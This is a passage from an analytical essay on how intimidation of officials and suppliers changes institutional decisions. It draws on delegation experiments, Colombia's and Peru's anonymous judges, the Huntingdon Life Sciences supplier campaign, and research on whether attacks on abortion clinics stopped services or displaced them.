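Most of these arrangements protect the official only if attackers blame whoever made the final decision. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to divide, and each point was worth three Swiss francs. The first player could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split, with nine each for himself and the second player and one each for the two recipients. He could also make the second player choose between the two splits. One recipient, chosen at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

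When the first player chose the unfair split himself, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the second player made the same choice, they took 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the second player. Delegating cut his punishment by 69 per cent, even though he could have prevented the unfair result by choosing the equal split.

The first players seem to have expected this. Only 17 per cent of them delegated when recipients could not punish, compared with 56 per cent when they could. In another version of the game, with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and recipients did not learn to punish delegators more. First players who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the equal split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one.

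Delegation did not clearly make recipients worse off in this experiment. With punishment available, 61 per cent of groups ended with the equal split when first players could delegate, and 63 per cent when they couldn't. But in three experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (*Self-Interest through Delegation*, 2010), recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Principals in those experiments repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Hiring may explain part of the difference between the studies, since a principal can drop an agent who gives too much away, while the first players in Zurich could not choose their second player.

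Principals in those experiments could avoid direct responsibility for being selfish, which is a different motive from escaping punishment. The two motives could combine in an office under threat, where an official who delegates for her own safety may also come to feel that the results are no longer her concern.

The evidence on machines is mixed. Bartling and Fischbacher also let some first players leave the choice to a computerised die. If the die produced the unfair split, recipients took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 if he had chosen it himself. Using the die reduced the blame he received, but much less than delegating to a person did. By contrast, *Hiding Behind Machines* reports an experiment suggesting that people rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. One possible reason is that some machines, unlike a die, seem to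 exercise judgement and so can look like the real decision-maker.

A game like this only partly resembles a public attack. Recipients knew who had made the choice, whereas people angry at an institution often attack the name they recognise or the person they can find. A player could lose at most about 21 francs. More importantly, recipients were punishing a choice that most people would call unfair and that they could no longer change. A drug trafficker who threatens a judge, by contrast, wants to prevent a correct verdict, so he has no reason to spare a senior judge who delegates the case if she can still influence the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about revenge for a decision than about organised intimidation.

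### Colombia's faceless judges

Colombia hid its judges' identities because drug traffickers were killing them. In the mid-1980s the traffickers tried to frighten the government into cancelling its extradition agreements with the United States. According to *Columbia's Faceless Justice* (2000), they intimidated, assaulted or murdered dozens of judges and prosecutors whom they could not bribe. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* reports that 48 judges, prosecutors and lawyers were killed in 1989.

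Colombia's government sent drug trafficking, terrorism and rebellion cases to special courts, later called regional courts, where judges, prosecutors and prosecution witnesses were anonymous. Cumaraswamy (1998) examined these courts for the United Nations in *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia*. When he visited in 1996, they had about 30,000 of the country's 1.6 million cases.

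Defendants could not see who was judging them. Until 1993 their lawyers could not question anonymous witnesses, and after that the need to hide the witness still made questioning difficult. Anonymous testimony alone was enough to keep a suspect in jail, though not to convict.

Anonymity also let the authorities count one witness several times. In December 1996 agents arrested 12 members of the oil workers' union and accused them, on the evidence of at least four anonymous informants, of helping guerrillas to blow up pipelines. Colombia's Attorney-General found that some of these informants were "cloned", meaning one person had testified as several. A defence lawyer who knew the witnesses' names could have spotted this immediately. The prosecution service admitted the cloning but refused to overturn the arrests.

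The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the courts had so far convicted up to 70 per cent of defendants, while ordinary courts convicted fewer than 10 per cent. Judges who felt safe may have been more willing to convict, but most of the early defendants were middlemen and contract killers, and they were easier to convict because they couldn't question the witnesses. Stronger evidence that anonymity helped came later, when an anonymous judge in Cali sentenced the leaders of the Cali cartel, the kind of defendants a named judge would have had most reason to fear.

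Cumaraswamy could not assess the courts' overall effect because no reliable record existed of how their cases ended. By the late 1990s the courts reached a final decision in only about 8 per cent of the cases they opened. If they still convicted 70 per cent of the defendants they judged, fewer than 6 per cent of cases ended in a conviction.

The courts also tried many people who were probably no threat to a judge. Researchers at the National University of Colombia found that a quarter of the defendants were peasants and another 18 per cent were street traders. Once a country has secret courts, police and prosecutors may find it convenient to use them for cases that don't need secrecy.

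The system was due to expire on 30 June 1999. That month, The New York Times' *Secretive Colombian Courts Survive Protests Over Rights* (1999) reported that the government was moving to extend it, despite objections from the United Nations and human rights groups. The International Commission of Jurists' *Colombia* (2001) describes how the country then replaced the regional courts with specialised district courts. Judges could no longer be anonymous, but prosecutors and witnesses still could in some cases. The Constitutional Court later overturned much of the law on the new courts.

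Judges who had convicted people anonymously now faced them without that protection. The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* (1999) reported that the judges feared revenge, although the large drug gangs had gone by then. The International Commission of Jurists' *Colombia* (2002) counted at least 64 judges, lawyers and prosecutors attacked between February 2000 and November 2001. Guerrillas and paramilitaries were fighting a war at the time, so this figure doesn't show whether losing anonymity had made judges less safe.

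### A treason trial in Peru

Peru used anonymous judges too, including in military courts that tried civilians for treason. A 1992 decree required military judges in terrorism cases to keep their identities secret and leave their judgments unsigned. In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reviewed the trials of four Chileans whom these courts had convicted.

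Lawyers for two of the four defendants asked to see the case file on 1 December 1993. Eight days later, the military court gave them 30 minutes with it. The court called them to view the file again on 5 January, heard their arguments on 6 January, and announced its verdict on 7 January. Both defendants received life sentences, with the first year confined to their cells.

The Inter-American Court found that Peru had violated the defendants' right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, mainly because the armed forces were fighting insurgents while trying people accused of belonging to insurgent groups, and because a government minister appointed the highest military judges. The judges' anonymity made the violation worse, since defendants could not assess the competence of judges they could not identify. The law also did not let these judges withdraw from a case.

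Anonymity caused some of the unfairness in this case, but not all of it. Thirty minutes with the file would have been too little even if the judge had been named. Peru could also have reduced the harm by letting judges withdraw and by having an independent official who knew their names check for conflicts of interest.

Peru had stopped using anonymous judges in its civilian terrorism courts in 1997, before this ruling. The Inter-American Court declared the trials of the four Chileans invalid but did not order their release, as it stressed in a press release (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 1999). Peru's highest military court rejected the judgment, claiming it "lacks impartiality".

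### Masked immigration officers

In the United States, many immigration officers now wear masks when they arrest people. California passed a law against this in 2025, and the federal government sued to stop the state from applying it to federal officers.

Officers who defend the masks say that anyone who films an arrest might identify them, publish their home addresses and put their families at risk. Judge Young did not believe the agents who gave this reason in the case about foreign students, but the danger could still be real. If officers did avoid lawful arrests for fear of attacks at home, masks would reduce that deterrence by making such attacks less likely.

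The accountability argument against hiding officers' identities is that people will struggle to complain about or sue an officer they can't identify. Someone who sees a masked man in plain clothes force a woman into a car also can't be sure that he is an officer. Hiding an arresting officer's identity may harm accountability more than hiding a judge's, because a judge's ruling leaves a record that a higher court can review without knowing who wrote it. When an officer uses too much force, identifying him may be the hardest part of the case.

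A visible badge number would meet part of this objection. It would let a court identify the officer without giving his name to a stranger who films him, as long as the agency releases the name when someone has a legitimate complaint. But a number doesn't hide the officer's face, so it wouldn't settle whether he needs a mask. To judge that, researchers would need to compare how often attackers have traced unmasked officers to their homes with how often they have traced masked officers who do similar work.

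### Measuring delegation under threat

Researchers seem to have rarely measured how often intimidation makes officials delegate. The laboratory players faced a small fine from someone they had treated unfairly, not a campaign to stop them doing their jobs. Colombia and Peru made whole groups of judges anonymous by law, so their experience can't show how many judges would have handed over dangerous cases if given the choice.

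Town planning offices would be a good place to measure it, provided that they record who made each decision. Some planning decisions make people furious, while others interest nobody but the applicant. Suppose that someone attacks a planning director over a controversial decision. A researcher could compare the decisions she signed in the year before the attack with those she signed in the year after:

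| Decisions signed by the director | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Routine | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

If she had been ill or busy, she would probably have handed over both kinds of decision at a similar rate. Instead, the fall was 25 points larger for contentious decisions than for the other kind. If that difference was 3 points over the same period in similar offices where nobody had attacked the director, the estimated effect of the attack is 22 points.

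These invented figures would measure direct deterrence. The researcher could measure the effect on bystanders by repeating the calculation for directors in nearby towns who had heard about the attack and comparing them with directors too far away to have heard. Appeals would help show whether the people who took over made worse decisions.

The researcher should also check whether delegation protected the director. *Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation*, by Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, examines who was blamed in media coverage for two contested European Union policies. A similar study of local news, along with records of threats, could show whether the public blamed the deputy who signed a decision or still the director.

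However, the person who signs a decision may not be the one who made it. A frightened director might make the decision herself and have her deputy sign it, so the office would lose accountability but not skill. She might also sign a decision that a consultant had in effect made. Confidential interviews with deputies and consultants could help uncover these arrangements, though people who depend on the director for work may not want to talk about them.

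## How does pressure on one person change an organisation's decisions?

An official who fears attack can hand a decision to someone else, or her employer can abandon the work. Attackers may not need to frighten anyone who does the work, because most organisations depend on banks, insurers, landlords and other suppliers that have little interest in it. Between 1999 and 2014, animal rights campaigners tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS), a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, by driving away its suppliers. Its bank, insurance broker and auditor left, and the British government kept the company going by replacing the bank and the broker.

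In other cases, pressure is harder to separate from fair criticism. The US Disinformation Governance Board closed in 2022, and the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost its leaders by 2024, after opponents attacked both their work and the people in charge.

### The supplier with the least to gain

A supplier weighs its profit from a client against the trouble the client may bring. Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of £5 million a year and can't operate without insurance, and its broker makes £30,000 a year from the account. To make the laboratory unprofitable, campaigners would have to cost it more than £5 million a year. They could also stop it operating by costing the broker slightly more than £30,000 a year, as long as no other broker would take the account. If the laboratory has several essential suppliers, campaigners can start with the one that earns least from it.

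The laboratory could offer the broker another £50,000 a year to stay, which would be much cheaper than closing. But the money would go to the firm, and few of its directors would accept phone calls at night or a brick through their window in return for a larger fee to their employer.

Organisations can also be more cautious than the people who work for them. If taking on a client gives each of 50 employees a 1 per cent chance of being attacked, each might reasonably accept the risk. But their manager faces a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one of them will be attacked (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, if the risks are independent). If that happened, people would ask why she had taken the client, whereas they are unlikely to ask about a client she turned away. Company lawyers have a similar incentive to be cautious, and perhaps so did the NIH staff who advised sex researchers to reword their applications.

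### How HLS lost its suppliers

The main group behind the campaign, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), organised protests against HLS and companies that dealt with it. Some activists also set fire to cars, threw bricks through windows and threatened to harm people's children. Charts in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-1005*, from October 2005, cover the beating of HLS's chief executive with a baseball bat at his home. They also cover attacks in Oklahoma on the home and office of Skip Boruchin, who traded in HLS shares.

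The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped banking for Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) after protests. The government then gave HLS an account at the Bank of England, an unprecedented step, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). The Independent's *Huntingdon Life forced to quit London for US shares listing* reports that HLS also decided to move its share listing from London to the US, partly because shareholders would have more privacy there.

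In 2002 activists demonstrated outside the offices of Marsh, HLS's insurance broker. They also disrupted a performance of *The Nutcracker* by the English National Ballet, which had Marsh's UK chairman, Hamish Ritchie, on its board. The ballet had nothing to gain from animal testing, so disrupting its performance was an easy way to embarrass him. Ritchie resigned from the ballet's board, Insurance Times reports, and Marsh gave up the HLS account.

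That December the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that the state would extend its help for HLS to insurance (Hansard, 2002). The British government had never insured a commercial company before, except against terrorism, and *Huntingdon bail-out*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, describes the cover as worldwide. Hewitt said the aim was to protect HLS from "criminal intimidation and assault" against its employees, their families and its suppliers (Times Higher Education).

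Early in 2003 Deloitte & Touche stopped auditing Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) after about two weeks of protests. Activists had targeted the accounting firm's directors at home, smashed its office windows and blocked its phone lines and email, according to Accountancy Age. HLS probably needed another Big Four firm as a replacement, but those firms seemed reluctant to put their staff at risk. Accountancy Age's *HLS risks delisting in the US* reports that American regulators could end trading in the company's shares if it failed to file audited accounts. HLS must have found a new auditor, because two years later its American parent company was ready to join the New York Stock Exchange. By then the targets of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) included taxi firms and building contractors, according to BioWorld.

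### The New York listing

The exchange accepted the parent company, Life Sciences Research, for listing on 22 August 2005. Chemistry World reports that SHAC published the contact details of the exchange's managers. According to BioWorld, another group, Win Animal Rights, claimed to have alerted 10,000 supporters to email and phone the exchange's staff.

On 7 September the company's executives were having breakfast at the exchange when officials told them that the listing would not go ahead that day. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Delays Listing for Target of Activists* gives the time as 8.40 am. The Scientist's *Animal extremists get company delisted* reports that the exchange's president, Catherine Kinney, personally told the chief executive of HLS but gave no explanation.

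Activists claimed the postponement as a victory. The biotechnology industry's trade body, BIO (2005), also treated it as an apparent reaction to threats and asked the exchange to reconsider. The exchange's general counsel, Richard Bernard, apologised to the company at the Senate hearing in October. He told senators that confidentiality rules prevented him from explaining the decision, according to India Environment Portal's *New York stock exchange says still reviewing life sciences listing* (2005).

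Pressure probably influenced the exchange, but this is an inference from the timing. Activists wanted credit for the result, and the industry wanted more protection from activists, so both had reason to attribute the result to pressure. The exchange had little to gain from listing one small company, and its staff had just learned how the listing might harm them. The company later listed on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange.

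### How prosecutions ended the campaign

By the end of 2001, the British government had strengthened the law on intimidating mail and proposed letting company directors at serious risk keep their home addresses secret. The advocacy group NAIA said American law protected animal businesses but not the companies that dealt with them. Within days of chairing the Senate hearing, James Inhofe introduced a bill to strengthen the law, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Inhofe Introduces Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2005). Congress passed a version in 2006.

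Even before the new law, an American jury convicted SHAC's US organisation and six campaigners in March 2006. In Britain, companies won injunctions that restricted protests, and in January 2009 a court sentenced seven activists to between four and 11 years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC ended its campaign in 2014, when HLS was still operating.

The sentences removed experienced organisers, and legal trouble had already taken up campaigners' time. One campaigner recalls in Common Dreams' *From "Terrorism" to Activism* (2015) that she spent nearly all her time on legal problems instead of campaigning. She had called hundreds of lawyers about dozens of lawsuits, but those she expected to defend unpopular speech mostly turned her down. The lawyers may have reasoned, like the HLS suppliers, that an unpopular client can bring trouble and little money.

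*The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression* (2021) traces the British conflict from 1999 to 2014. Prosecution ended the campaign, but the paper finds that the crackdown also discouraged lawful protest, radicalised some activists and made the situation worse for the companies that activists targeted.

### A clinic loses its lease

An organisation can also be vulnerable through its landlord. In September 2022 DuPont Clinic, an abortion provider in Washington, D.C., leased a medical suite in Beverly Hills, California, from the property company Douglas Emmett. Opponents distributed flyers, and in April 2023 three people asked the city council to block the clinic.

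City officials then met the landlord several times. They raised the prospect of bomb threats and gunmen, although they had no intelligence of a specific threat, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*. They also planned to send the building's other tenants a letter warning of possible violence. On 12 June 2023 Douglas Emmett told the clinic it was rescinding the lease, citing the letter as one reason. The landlord also complained that the clinic had not disclosed its focus on late abortions or the protests at its Washington site, according to the Beverly Hills Courier's *Abortion clinic takes legal action over lease* (2023).

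The city denies wrongdoing. It settled with the state in October 2024, agreeing to train its staff but paying no fine, CalMatters (2024) reports. If the state's account is right, city officials who wanted to avoid more protests frightened the landlord, so the protesters did not have to.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

In spring 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a board to coordinate its work against disinformation, led by Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation expert. The board was meant to provide safeguards for work the department had been doing for years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*. The department halted the board in May after weeks of attacks, some aimed at Jankowicz (CNN, 2022). She resigned that month, and the department closed the board on 24 August.

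Much of the criticism was about the board itself. According to Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board*, opponents, including civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials as well as conservatives, said the board's mission was unclear and that it could stifle free expression. The Washington Times (2022) describes a botched launch and reports that the department's advisory council voted unanimously for a report that found the board unnecessary.

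The council's advice is a good reason not to revive the board, but it came after the department had halted the board in May, so it can't explain that decision. The board might have failed even if nobody had mentioned Jankowicz. The department also lost little by giving it up. It still called countering disinformation critical to its missions, Homeland Security Today reports, and could continue that work without the board. If the board would have provided guardrails, closing it may have removed a safeguard while leaving in place the work that worried its critics.

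### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, studied the abuse of social media, including rumours about American elections and COVID-19. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left that post in November 2023. Its research director, Renée DiResta, left in June 2024 after her contract was not renewed.

Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the observatory would no longer study elections and that some remaining staff had been told to look for other jobs. Conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, accusing them of colluding with the government to censor speech. Stanford had spent millions of dollars on its defence. A House committee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan had also subpoenaed documents and, according to Platformer, published students' names.

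The university denied that it was dismantling the group. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in an update that outside pressure had not led Stanford to shut it down, that its founding grants would soon run out, and that Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons. Staff would still study some questions about misinformation around the 2024 election. The university also told Michigan Public that it remained concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

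Jordan claimed credit, posting "Free speech wins again!" (Jackson, 2024, *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*). In *A Rare Win for Free Speech* (2024), the journalist Matt Taibbi, a critic of the observatory, called the news a seeming win for opponents of censorship but asked whether it was illusory. These critics considered the pressure a proper response because they believed the observatory had helped officials suppress lawful speech.

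Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. A university that admits giving way invites more lawsuits, and a politician gains by claiming a victory. Stanford's explanation about money could be true and pressure could still have played a part, because legal bills made the group more expensive to keep and may have put off new funders. It would help to know whether funders refused to renew their grants and why, and how often Stanford closes other research groups when their first grants end.

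### What made organisations yield or hold

A legal duty to continue can protect a frightened manager, because she can tell angry callers that she has no choice. In Tulare, California, a property owners' association tried to keep out a clinic that offered abortions, partly because it might attract pickets. A state appeals court ruled against the association in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *CA abortion rights may trump land covenants, restrictions*. The court relied on abortion rights, but its ruling also means that a nervous neighbour can't use the association's restriction to exclude a clinic. In Beverly Hills, the state acted more than a year after a clinic had lost its lease, even though California's constitution already protected abortion rights.

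The number of possible suppliers matters too. Suppose each of four auditors has an independent 30 per cent chance of being willing to take a client. The chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent

If the client needs five services like this, its chance of finding all five is 0.76⁵, or about 25 per cent. With 20 possible suppliers for each service, it would be over 99 per cent. The real chances are probably lower, because suppliers learn from one another. After Deloitte left HLS, the other large firms knew what to expect, and activists could concentrate on any firm that replaced it. A supplier that can't be driven away solves the problem for one service, however many others refuse. The British government acted as that supplier for HLS's banking and insurance.

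Legal costs can make an organisation give way even when it expects to win. Stanford had to pay to defend its staff and students whether or not the claims had merit. An organisation that sues over its losses can also face high costs. DuPont Clinic sued Beverly Hills, but a judge struck out nearly all its claims in December 2024, according to the Beverly Hills Courier's *Court Rules for City in DuPont Case* (2024). Brewster's *DuPont Clinic files new lawsuit against city* (2025) reports that the city then sought about $400,000 in legal fees from the clinic, which had already spent over $2 million on construction. The clinic appealed and filed a second lawsuit.

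Public support helped HLS most when it came with a service the company had lost. BIO's letter criticising the New York Stock Exchange did not get HLS listed immediately, whereas an account at the Bank of England let the company pay its bills. The Disinformation Governance Board received neither public support nor practical help from its advisory council, which recommended closing it.

### Telling intimidation from accountability

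Critics of an organisation usually want to change its decisions, so a changed decision doesn't prove that they intimidated anyone. One way to tell intimidation from criticism is to imagine their campaign without anything that would make people afraid for themselves or their families. If the critics could still make their whole case, the parts removed were intimidation.

SHAC could have explained its objections to HLS, and asked Deloitte to stop auditing it, without anyone visiting directors' homes. Peaceful pickets and boycotts also pass the test, even if they cost a company a lot of money. HLS had faced ordinary accountability in 1997, when a television documentary showed staff mistreating beagles. A court later convicted two of the employees. The film harmed the company, but its makers could not have presented their evidence without showing what the staff had done.

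Critics of the Disinformation Governance Board had to name Jankowicz and discuss her record to question the choice of her. That was legitimate even if it was unpleasant for her, but threats against her would not have been. Congress could examine Stanford's dealings with officials, and subpoena documents about them, without publishing students' names. In Beverly Hills, a warning about gunmen would have helped the landlord protect its tenants if it had been based on real intelligence, but without evidence it could only frighten them.

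Lawsuits are harder to classify because even a justified claim causes the defendant expense and worry. More useful tests are whether the claimant has a reasonable chance of winning and whether a court can dismiss a weak case before the legal costs become a punishment.

The test also applies to governments that try to stop intimidation. Corporate Watch's *When Co-option Fails* (2014) argues that British governments invoked the "rule of law" to justify repressing protest. A law against smashing an auditor's windows still lets campaigners object to the audit, but a law against putting any pressure on suppliers would ban that objection too.

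## Does the deterred work stop, or does it move elsewhere?

Huntingdon Life Sciences went on paying its bills through the Bank of England after the Royal Bank of Scotland stopped serving it. Counting the banks that left would therefore have overstated the campaign's harm to the company. Counts of dropped stories, resignations or closed clinics can also overstate the harm, because someone else may do the work that frightened people give up.

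Attacks on American abortion clinics provide the best evidence of this displacement. A patient who can't get an abortion in one county may be able to get one in the next, and birth records help show how many women couldn't get one anywhere.

### What happened in the counties attacked

Between 1973 and 2003, opponents of abortion carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders against American clinics and their staff. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2011) compared the change in abortion services after a county's first attack with the change over the same years in counties without an attack, adjusting for income, employment and state abortion laws. The data came from a near-complete survey of abortion providers up to 2000, by which time 140 counties had suffered an attack.

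Attackers chose places with many clinics, and the abortion rate was about four times as high in the counties they attacked as in the others. Comparing the two groups without a before-and-after comparison would therefore make it falsely appear that violence increases the number of providers.

After an attack on a clinic, the number of abortion providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 6 to 9 per cent, and the abortion rate fell by 8 to 9 per cent. Almost all the losses were outside hospitals. Clinics that performed 400 to 999 abortions a year became about a third less common, while the number of larger clinics hardly changed. Jacobson and Royer suggest that the largest clinics, many of them part of national chains, could afford repairs and extra security.

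Abortion rates were flat or rising in the years before an attack and fell afterwards, so an existing decline in abortion services probably does not explain these results. Local newspapers also did not publish more articles about abortion in the months before an attack, although only 10 places had complete newspaper records. In further tests, Jacobson and Royer compared only counties that suffered an attack at some point, and allowed each county to follow its own long-term trend. In most of these tests, the abortion rate fell by 5 to 6 per cent, and some estimates were no longer statistically significant. The effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than the main figures suggest.

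### Where the patients went

Jacobson and Royer looked at births to find out how many women went without an abortion. Official records assign births to the county where the mother lives. Births rose by about 1 per cent between 7 and 11 months after an attack, then returned to normal, as one would expect if some women in early pregnancy had been unable to end it. Across the 140 counties, the rise amounts to roughly 6,000 births, compared with 45,000 to 70,000 fewer abortions in the first year, so only about one in ten of the missing abortions became a birth.

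Jacobson and Royer then looked at counties within 50 miles of an attack, where abortions outside hospitals rose enough to replace about 65 per cent of the loss. They point out that the margin of error allows for full replacement, but it also allows for almost none.

In the abstract of a June 2010 draft of the study, Jacobson and Royer wrote that a rise in nearby areas offset "roughly 90 percent" of the fall. The same draft puts the offset in neighbouring counties at about two-thirds, so the 90 per cent seems to be based on the births. The published abstract omits the figure and says only that the overall effect is "much smaller" once travel is counted. That is the safer conclusion, because a pregnancy that did not end in a birth did not necessarily end in an abortion nearby.

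Some of the women missing from the abortion counts probably travelled further. Even in 1992, about a quarter of abortions took place more than 50 miles from the woman's home. Others may have taken more care to avoid pregnancy, and some clinics may have reported fewer abortions than they performed.

### Fear or fire damage?

If an arson attack closes a clinic but frightens no one, repairing the building can undo most of the harm. Jacobson and Royer found two signs that fear also played a part. The numbers of abortions and providers did not fall further where attacks had caused more expensive damage, and they fell nearly ten times as much after murders and attempted murders, which destroy little property.

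The murders also seem to have deterred clinics that were not attacked. The killers targeted clinics that performed many abortions, but the number of clinics performing between 30 and 399 a year fell by 72 per cent in the same counties. Jacobson and Royer think this was almost certainly a reaction to the violence, since nobody had damaged those clinics. However, the data include only three fatal attacks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

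After the other attacks, fear may have led doctors to stop offering abortions or patients to avoid any clinic in the area, and it isn't clear which. In an earlier study that Jacobson and Royer describe, protesters approached 300 women outside a clinic in Buffalo, New York. Many were upset, but none changed her mind about having an abortion. Patients like these might avoid a bombed clinic, but they would probably look for another.

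The comparison between counties also misses any fear that spread across the whole country. If a murder in Florida persuaded doctors in Ohio to give up abortion work, counties with and without attacks would both lose providers, and the difference between them would stay the same. Nationally, the number of providers relative to population fell by more than 40 per cent from its peak around 1980, but nobody knows how much of that was due to violence. Jacobson and Royer show that local losses were largely made up elsewhere, but not whether the attacks also reduced the number of providers nationwide.

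### What displacement requires

Work moves only if people still want it done and someone else can do it. Jacobson and Royer compare their results with Becker and Rubinstein's research on Israeli bus passengers after suicide bombings. Frequent passengers did not change their habits in the long run, and some people took taxis instead. Abortion patients also had a strong reason to find an alternative.

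More women failed to find another provider where alternatives were scarce. After an attack, births did not rise in the quarter of counties with the most providers per woman, but they rose by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent in the rest. Counties with few providers also tended to border others with few, so a woman who couldn't use her local clinic had to travel further.

Even when the work moves elsewhere, patients are worse off. A woman who travels to another county may lose a day's wages, pay for childcare and have the abortion later in pregnancy. The clinic that treats her has to fit her in among its own patients. Abortion statistics don't show any of this, because they would be the same whether her journey took 20 minutes or two days.

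### The arithmetic of redundancy

Having several people who can do the same job protects an institution, but less than one might expect. Suppose that each reviewer on the software project has a 0.3 chance of withdrawing after an attack on a colleague. If k reviewers remain and decide independently, the chance of losing all of them is:

0.3ᵏ

A sole reviewer is lost 30 per cent of the time, but five reviewers are all lost only 0.24 per cent of the time.

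Reviewers who have read the same article about the same colleague probably don't decide independently. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack looks like something that could happen to any of them, in which case each withdraws with probability 0.9. Otherwise it looks like a private quarrel, and each withdraws with probability 0.15. Each reviewer's overall chance of withdrawing is still 0.3:

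(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 0.3

But the chance of losing all five is now:

(0.2 × 0.9⁵) + (0.8 × 0.15⁵) = 11.8 per cent

This is almost 50 times higher than before, although no individual reviewer is any more timid.

| Reviewers | All withdraw, independent decisions | All withdraw, shared fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 11.8% |
| 20 | Less than one in a billion | 2.4% |

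If everyone withdrew whenever the attack looked general, adding reviewers could not bring the chance below 20 per cent. Recruiting people who face different risks would help more than recruiting more people who face the same one. A pseudonymous reviewer in another country might keep working when five colleagues who use their real names all stop.

The project can also fail when only some of its people withdraw. Suppose five reviewers each handle 20 submissions a week and could manage at most 25. If one withdraws, the other four can just cover all 100 submissions. If two withdraw, 25 submissions a week go unread. If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least two will, so the project needs spare capacity as well as substitutes.

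### Wichita after George Tiller

George Tiller ran the only abortion clinic in Wichita, Kansas, and was one of the few American doctors who openly performed abortions late in pregnancy. An anti-abortion extremist shot him dead at his church on 31 May 2009. On 9 June his family announced that the clinic would close permanently, according to MPR News' *Slain Kansas abortion provider's clinic to close* (2009).

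None of the earlier murders had closed a clinic for good. Jacobson and Royer suggest that this was because those clinics employed several doctors and were not private practices. But Tiller's clinic had other doctors too. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that LeRoy Carhart of Nebraska and two doctors from California took turns working there. The clinic had no second owner, however, so when Tiller's family decided to close it, the remaining doctors had nowhere in Wichita to work.

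Some of the work moved elsewhere quickly. Warren Hern was seeing some of Tiller's patients at his own clinic in Boulder, Colorado, more than 400 miles away, by the time the closure was announced or within days of it. Two of Tiller's doctors later worked in Albuquerque, New Mexico, according to Daily Kos' *Open thread for night owls*. Even a protester outside the Wichita clinic accepted that patients were going to Nebraska and Kansas City instead, and told a reporter "we haven't stopped abortion" (LAist). All of these places are more than 50 miles from Wichita, so a comparison of neighbouring counties would have missed this displacement.

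Wichita had no abortion clinic for almost four years after George Tiller's murder. Daily Kos reports that a local doctor, Mila Means, tried to offer abortions at her practice, but her landlord refused. South Wind Women's Center opened in April 2013, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Abortion Services Return to Town Where George Tiller Was Murdered* (2014). By then Kansas had banned abortions after a fetus could survive outside the womb, so the new clinic could not have replaced all of Tiller's work, regardless of whether its staff feared violence.

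When Tiller died, patients who needed late abortions lost one of the very few doctors in the country who performed them. His death also left the other doctors more exposed, because attackers who wanted to stop these abortions had fewer targets.

### Threats and substitutes today

Several kinds of attack on abortion providers increased from 2024 to 2025, according to the *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report* by the National Abortion Federation, an association of providers. The federation's members reported 81 death threats or other threats of harm, up from 38. Stalking incidents rose from 19 to 40, arsons from none to four and blockades from one to six. Reports of picketing fell by about half.

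The doubling in threats looks less dramatic over a longer period. The National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report* gives 296 threats across 2023 and 2024. If both reports count threats in the same way, about 258 of these were in 2023, three times as many as in 2025. NAF warns that clinic closures make years hard to compare and that many incidents go unreported.

Reports of harassing calls, emails and posts rose from 1,899 to 69,740, but 65,235 of these came from one campaign against a clinic in Boulder that had planned a sex education course. Without that campaign, the total would still have more than doubled, to 4,505. Threats were spread much more widely. Raw Story's *Increased death threats against abortion providers pinned on Trump pardons* reports that more than 60 of the roughly 300 facilities and workers that answered NAF's survey had received one. Threats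 spread across many targets may create more shared fear than the same number aimed at one clinic.

Doctors can now prescribe abortion pills remotely and post them to patients, an option that hardly existed during the years Jacobson and Royer studied. This accounted for 5 per cent of US abortions in April 2022 and 29 per cent in December 2025, according to the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026). There are now more abortions than before June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, even though state bans have since closed dozens of clinics. The bans show how much work can move when clinics close, although a ban is different from intimidation.

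Remote prescribing of abortion pills makes a patient less dependent on any one building, since a bomb in her county can't close a clinic that operates from another state. But one remote clinic may serve patients in many places, so frightening its staff could cut off access for all of them at once. Pills also can't replace the procedures Tiller performed late in pregnancy.

### Posts that only one person can hold

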